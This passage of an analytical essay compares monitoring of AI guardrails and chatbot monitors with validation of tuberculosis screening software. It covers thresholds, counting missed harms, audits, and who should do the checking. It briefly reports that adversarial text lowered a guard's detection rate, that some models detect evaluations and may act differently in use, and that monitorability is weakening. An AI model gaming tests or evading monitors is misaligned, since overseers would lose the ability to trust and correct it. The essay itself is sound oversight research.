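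On older benchmarks gpt-oss-safeguard was no better than some ordinary guards, so being given the rule probably explains much of its advantage. Its task was also easier than it would be in practice, because Zhao and colleagues gave it the exact rule at issue each time, while a company would have to supply a whole rulebook or guess which rule applied. It also flagged 27% of the harmless requests in the plainer version of the test, and missed more than half of the harmful replies.

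A guard may not use the rule it receives. Sadhu and colleagues tested a guard that takes written policies. It identified the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, but its verdicts barely changed when they swapped that clause for one permitting the same conduct. The other guards and probes did as well without the rule as with it. Models that reasoned step by step did respond to the rule, which is the strongest evidence that instructions can work. But in She and colleagues' study, neither warning the guard about the added documents nor having it reason more made much difference.

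### Which failures fit the three kinds of shift?

Sorting these failures by cause shows where threshold recalibration would help.

| Change | Examples | Would a new threshold fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | A guard reads replies from a chatbot that rarely says anything harmful | Sensitivity hasn't changed, but the best threshold may have |
| Score shift | An update to the model under a probe | Yes, almost completely |
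| Spectrum shift | Harmful requests in official language, small lung collapses, new kinds of harmless document | Only by trading missed cases for false alarms |
| Score and spectrum shift together | Languages with little text online | Partly |

Some of these placements are uncertain. Zhao and colleagues report only verdicts, so Qwen3Guard may have ranked the rewritten requests well and just needed a much lower threshold.

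Several failures don't fit in the table. The most basic is that the definition of harm changes from place to place. Tuberculosis is the same disease in Manila and Lesotho, and a laboratory culture can determine who has it. But a request can be legal in one country and illegal in another, so the same text with the same score needs a different verdict in each. No score threshold can produce both verdicts, because the right answer depends on something outside the text.

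Other systems produce almost no intermediate scores, which leaves little to recalibrate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guardrail that reasons before it answers and gives 99.8% of its scores as zero or one. It kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity when its false-alarm rate was held to 1%. If other reasoning guardrails behave this way, the approach that best follows written rules may also be the hardest to tune.

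Inconsistent answers are a separate problem, because all three kinds of shift presuppose that the same input gets the same score. A model that ignores the image or the rule is another separate problem, and it can still do well on a benchmark for the wrong reasons.

Finally, some users try to get past the filter. When Zhao and colleagues added text designed to fool guards, the share of harmful requests that gpt-oss-safeguard caught fell from 72% to 43%. This resembles a spectrum shift, except that it keeps changing as users adapt to the filter, whereas people with tuberculosis don't alter their X-rays to score below the software's threshold.

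## How far do local validation and monitoring carry over to general-purpose AI?

Most of the tuberculosis practices carry over to general-purpose AI when failures are common and a person can recognise them. A hospital can find out in a few weeks how often a chatbot gets the hospital's own rules wrong. Rare harms are much harder to measure. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, hardly any organisation could label enough conversations to learn how many harmful ones a monitor misses, and methods that need less labelling can be badly biased.

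Either providers or deployers could do the checking. A provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, develops a model and supplies it to others. A deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses the model in its work.

### A test set from the place of use

*The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan tested an AI agent before its staff used it. An agent is a model that can use tools, in this case to search files and run code. The team compared three models that anyone can download on their Japanese medical exam results and on practical features such as the ability to read images. It chose Kimi K2.6, which scored 480 out of 500 on the 2026 national licensing exam.

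The developers then wrote 180 questions about documents the hospital uses and asked the model each one three times. Without the documents, the model answered 10.7% correctly. With ten passages from a single search, it answered 81.3% correctly. When it could search the documents and run code itself, it answered 97.2% correctly. The improvement over the single search came from questions that required filtering or counting, where accuracy rose from 16.7% to 87.8%.

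The same model produced all three results, so its exam score could not have predicted them. A deployer therefore has to test the whole system its staff will use, including the search tool and the instructions. A tuberculosis programme has to test software together with its own X-ray machine for the same reason.

The 97.2% may be too optimistic for daily use. The system's developers wrote the questions, and a program graded the answers. Doctors in a hurry ask vaguer questions. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that benchmarks fail to predict results in real care because they leave out factors such as unclear questions and long conversations. It adds that no benchmark, however good, can show that its score is a proxy for patient outcomes. The Hokkaido team has not yet studied how the system affects users and their work.

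Asking users to rate a model is easier than checking its output, but their ratings leave out any errors they didn't notice. In *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), 22 radiologists tried a locally run model over seven days and gave its translations of reports a median rating of 9.5 out of 10 and its guideline recommendations 8.5. Like the Manila health worker's 70-out-of-100 confidence in CAD4TB, these ratings record users' opinions and don't check the output independently as a sputum test would.

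### Matching the alarms to the reviewers

Setting a threshold to match the capacity for follow-up works for AI monitors as it does for tuberculosis software. A monitor is a program, often a language model, that reads conversations or an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones for a person to review.

Suppose a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity reads a million conversations, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful.

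| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |

Only one in 112 flagged conversations is harmful, although the monitor is far more specific than any tuberculosis product at the same sensitivity. Reviewing the flagged conversations at three minutes each would take about 500 hours.

If the company can review only 1,000 conversations, it has to raise the threshold. Assuming the scores follow bell curves like those in the earlier example, the monitor then catches 69 harmful conversations instead of 90. Catching the other 21 would take about 9,100 more reviews, or roughly 430 each. That many reviews would be worthwhile if the conversations are about planning an attack, but not if they contain rude jokes.

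The company can set this threshold without labelling anything, because harm is so rare that the flag rate (1.009%) is almost the same as the false-alarm rate (1%). If an update doubles the number of flags, staff can reset the threshold within a day to restore the old workload. But as in Manila, a stable workload doesn't show whether the monitor still catches the same share of harm.

### Why the misses are so hard to count

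Measuring the monitor's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes 138 harmful conversations, as in WHO's toolkit. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, finding that many would mean labelling about 1.4 million. One full-time reviewer spending three minutes on each conversation would need about 35 years.

The labels would also have to be extremely accurate. If reviewers wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 1,000 as harmful, the 138 real cases would be mixed with about 1,380 false ones. The monitor would correctly leave nearly all of the false ones unflagged, so its measured sensitivity would be about 9%. A second reviewer could correct most of these errors by rereading the roughly 1,500 conversations labelled harmful.

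A random audit of unflagged conversations has the same difficulty. In the earlier tuberculosis example, 3,000 negative tests showed that sensitivity was at least 85%. If 3,000 unflagged conversations all turn out to be harmless, up to 0.1% of the rest could still be harmful. That would be 990 missed conversations, so the monitor's sensitivity could be as low as 8%.

Audits are much more useful for common failures. If a chatbot gives wrong answers in 5% of conversations, a reviewer can estimate that rate to within about 2 percentage points by reading 400 chosen at random. The conversations are usually already on record, whereas a tuberculosis programme has to collect sputum while the person is still there. The main obstacle is privacy, because people tell chatbots things they would not want a reviewer to read.

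### Cheaper routes, and how each can mislead

Reviewers can label fewer conversations by reading every flagged one and a random sample of the rest, then weighting the sample. Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 harmful conversations, and reviewers read 1 in 100 of the unflagged conversations, so that each harmful one they find there counts as 100. About 90% of the time, they will find none of the 10 misses and conclude that the monitor caught everything. If they find one, they will estimate the monitor's sensitivity at 47% instead of 90%. The estimated number of misses is correct on average over many repetitions, but a company usually takes only one sample.

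Sampling more heavily just below the threshold helps. If scores follow a bell curve, the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations would contain about six of the 10 misses. But scores may not follow that curve. A harmful request that looks entirely innocent may score near zero, and reviewers who concentrate on high scores will rarely see it.

Staff can also look for harmful examples without reading everything, by searching for keywords, following up complaints or having a second model do the first round of labelling. Each method finds some kinds of harm more easily than others. Someone who asked for dangerous help and got it has no reason to complain, and a second model may miss the same disguised requests as the monitor.

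Teams can also write harmful examples or have a model generate them. These synthetic cases take little effort to produce and expose no real user's conversation. But their mix of easy and hard cases is a guess, and a monitor may learn to recognise their style.

To see how much the mix matters, suppose 80 of the 100 harmful conversations are plain and 20 are disguised. The monitor catches 78 of the plain ones and 12 of the disguised.

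| Test set | Share disguised | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful conversations | 20% | 90% |
| Only cases that a keyword search can find | 0% | 98% |
| Synthetic cases, half of them disguised | 50% | 79% |

The monitor is the same in every row. This is spectrum shift again, and it can make estimates of the monitor's performance too high or too low. A sensible compromise is to report results for plain and disguised cases separately and to measure false alarms on real conversations. A synthetic set is better for comparing two versions of a monitor than for estimating how much real harm either one misses, though the comparison can mislead if one version is better only on kinds of case that the set overrepresents.

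### Results for different users

Breaking results down by user group is harder for a chatbot than for an X-ray programme, because the deployer often doesn't know who is using it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring in 2025. Participants said it matters a great deal whether the users are children, doctors or office workers, and that deployers lack good ways to find out without collecting personal details (Rao, Keller and colleagues, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, 2026).

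A deployer can start with what it already records, such as the language, the department and the type of task. Language should come first, because some models refused harmful requests much less often in languages with little text online. A team needs about 200 labelled questions in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 90% accuracy in one and 80% in another. The radiology pilot, which included only two senior attending radiologists, was far too small for this kind of comparison.

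### New versions, and providers who change them remotely

A deployer can rerun stored questions on a new version of a chatbot, as a tuberculosis programme can rescore stored X-rays. Because a chatbot's answers vary, the deployer should also run the old version twice to see how many answers change without an update. Suppose the old version is stable, and on 180 questions the new one gets 10 wrong that the old one got right, and two right that the old one got wrong. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

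Long conversations are harder to reuse. An X-ray stays the same whichever software version reads it, but a user's second message responds to the old model's first reply. If the new model replies differently, the rest of the stored conversation no longer fits. The deployer then needs new conversations or simulated users, and simulated users have the same problems as synthetic cases.

A more basic problem is that deployers may not know when a model has been updated. Many use the model over the internet, so the provider can change it, or the filters around it, without the deployer installing anything. Rao and colleagues' participants listed rapid releases from vendors among the obstacles to monitoring. To guard against unnoticed changes, deployers can ask the provider for a fixed, dated version and run the same short test every day. If a model normally gets 5 of 100 questions wrong and one day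 gets 20 wrong, something has almost certainly changed.

The hospital in Hokkaido avoids remote changes by running the model on its own server, inside a closed network. But it has to maintain a machine with eight high-end graphics processors and arrange any improvements itself.

### Keeping the test secret

The reasons for withholding test X-rays from developers apply equally to chatbots. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025) of the US Food and Drug Administration warn in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* that developers may optimise a model for a known test in ways that worsen its performance on other tasks and data.

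A new exam can test models on unseen questions, but only models released before the exam are certain not to have trained on it. Japan held its 2026 licensing exam in February. DeepSeek V3.2, one of Hokkaido's three candidates, came out the previous December, so it can't have trained on the questions. The other two, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, came out in April, so the exam's date doesn't rule out that they had seen some of them.

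FIND can keep its X-rays secret because it controls the platform on which the software runs. A deployer that tests a model over the internet sends its questions to the provider each time. It would need a contract that forbids the provider to train on them, and it would have little way to check that the provider complied. Running the model in-house solves this problem too. Deployers can also spoil their own tests by adjusting their instructions to the model until it does well on one set of questions, so they should set some questions aside for a final check.

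### Where the comparison is weakest

One study can cover most of what matters about tuberculosis software because the software does a single task, whereas a general model may do hundreds. *CardioBench* (2026), which tested seven models on data from one teaching hospital's heart patients, found large differences between tasks and advises against combining the tasks into a single score. Its results may not hold at other hospitals, because patients, record-keeping and routines differ.

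Testing each task properly quickly becomes a lot of work. The Hokkaido team tried its agent four times on each of 13 kinds of task, and the agent used the expected tools every time on 12 of them. Four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%. Using the expected tools also doesn't guarantee a correct result.

Many of these tasks also have no reference standard comparable to a sputum culture. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out that evaluators of free text and long dialogues still face familiar questions, including what to use as the reference standard and how many cases they need. A question about a hospital's fee schedule has a right answer, but there may be none for whether a reply to a distressed person was harmful. If two trained reviewers agree on only 80% of difficult conversations, a monitor's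 90% sensitivity depends heavily on which reviewer's labels are used.

Users also change in response to the system. Some look for ways around a filter, as the previous section described. Others come to trust the system and stop checking its answers, which researchers call automation bias. Suppose doctors catch nine in ten of a chatbot's errors in the first month but only five in ten by the sixth. Five times as many errors then reach patients, although the model is as accurate as before. A deployer would notice this only by studying the doctors and the model together, which *CardioBench* also recommends.

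The last difference is that a language model may detect that it is being tested, whereas tuberculosis software scores an image the same way whether it comes from a patient or an evaluator. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that some models can detect evaluations, which raises the suspicion that these models behave differently in ordinary use.

That possibility makes good test results weaker evidence about ordinary use and strengthens the case for checking real conversations. Checking them may also be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's own tests of models before their release, that several of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening. In the technical report behind the article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and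 colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

### What official bodies ask for

The most detailed expectations come from the European Union and fall almost entirely on providers. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers with the most advanced models. The people who led the drafting assumed this meant about five to 15 companies.

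Under the chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, the companies that sign promise to:

- Monitor their models after release. Suggested methods include user feedback, incident forms, rewards for reporting flaws and privacy-preserving logs.
- Give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, normally including versions with the fewest safeguards, and not train on the evaluators' tests without permission.
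- Complete a new risk assessment before releasing a changed model, if the change seriously undermines their earlier reasons for considering it safe.
- Report serious incidents within a deadline that starts when they learn of their model's involvement. They have two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health.

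The promise to assess changed models comes closest to the retesting that tuberculosis programmes need. But that assessment covers large-scale dangers, so an updated model could pass it and still perform much worse on a hospital's own documents.

The transparency chapter covers a wider group of providers. According to an unofficial copy of the *Code of Practice* (2025), the chapter's signatories agree to update their documentation for new versions and to answer questions from companies that build on their models, normally within 14 days. This should help those companies find out what an update changed. A hospital that only subscribes to a chatbot may not be entitled to the same answers.

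The AI Act will also require deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them according to the provider's instructions, but the EU has postponed this duty, among others.

In the United States, NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI also calls for monitoring after release, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes, but the guidance is voluntary. Rao and colleagues' report, which NIST published in March 2026, draws on the workshops and 87 papers to list open questions, including who should monitor, how often, and what should trigger a new evaluation. Participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against, and the report doesn't set any. Deployers therefore have nothing as concrete as WHO's toolkit, which at least specifies how many people a tuberculosis programme should test.

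The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some failures of AI agents, such as using outdated information, may appear only in real use, which is a reason not to rely on pre-release tests. It also describes systematic tests of agents' reliability as limited and lacking common standards.

### Should providers or deployers do the checking?

The best argument for providers is that they see far more conversations than deployers do. At the rate in the example, a deployer with 10,000 conversations a month would have about one harmful conversation a month and would need more than 11 years to accumulate 138. A provider with ten million conversations a day would have that many within four hours, though it would still have to find them. Providers can also examine a model's internal workings and test it without its safeguards, and only they can fix a model that they keep on their own computers.

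But providers have a commercial interest in good results, and Epic's sepsis model shows that a developer's own figures may be of little use to a hospital. Developers also often can't tell how people use their models unless deployers monitor that use and share what they learn, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues.

Deployers know the work and what a correct answer looks like. No provider could have discovered that the model answered only 16.7% of Hokkaido's filtering and counting questions correctly with a single search. Deployers can also see what happens after the model answers. But many lack the staff to design a good test. One workshop participant warned that organisations without enough AI experts could end up with blind spots and too much confidence.

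Who should test for a failure depends on the type of failure. Deployers should test for common mistakes, using questions they know the answers to, because a few hundred questions are enough and nobody else can write them. Providers should look for rare and severe harms, and independent evaluators should check the providers' work because customers can't.

Deployers will still find some of the rare harms, and providers need to hear about them. Privacy law and contracts may prevent a deployer from sharing conversations, but it could often share counts of how many it screened, flagged, reviewed and confirmed as harmful. At the example's rate, 138 deployers with 10,000 conversations a month each would together have about 138 harmful ones a month. Adding up their counts would make sense only if they all defined harm the same way and audited some of the conversations their monitors didn't flag.
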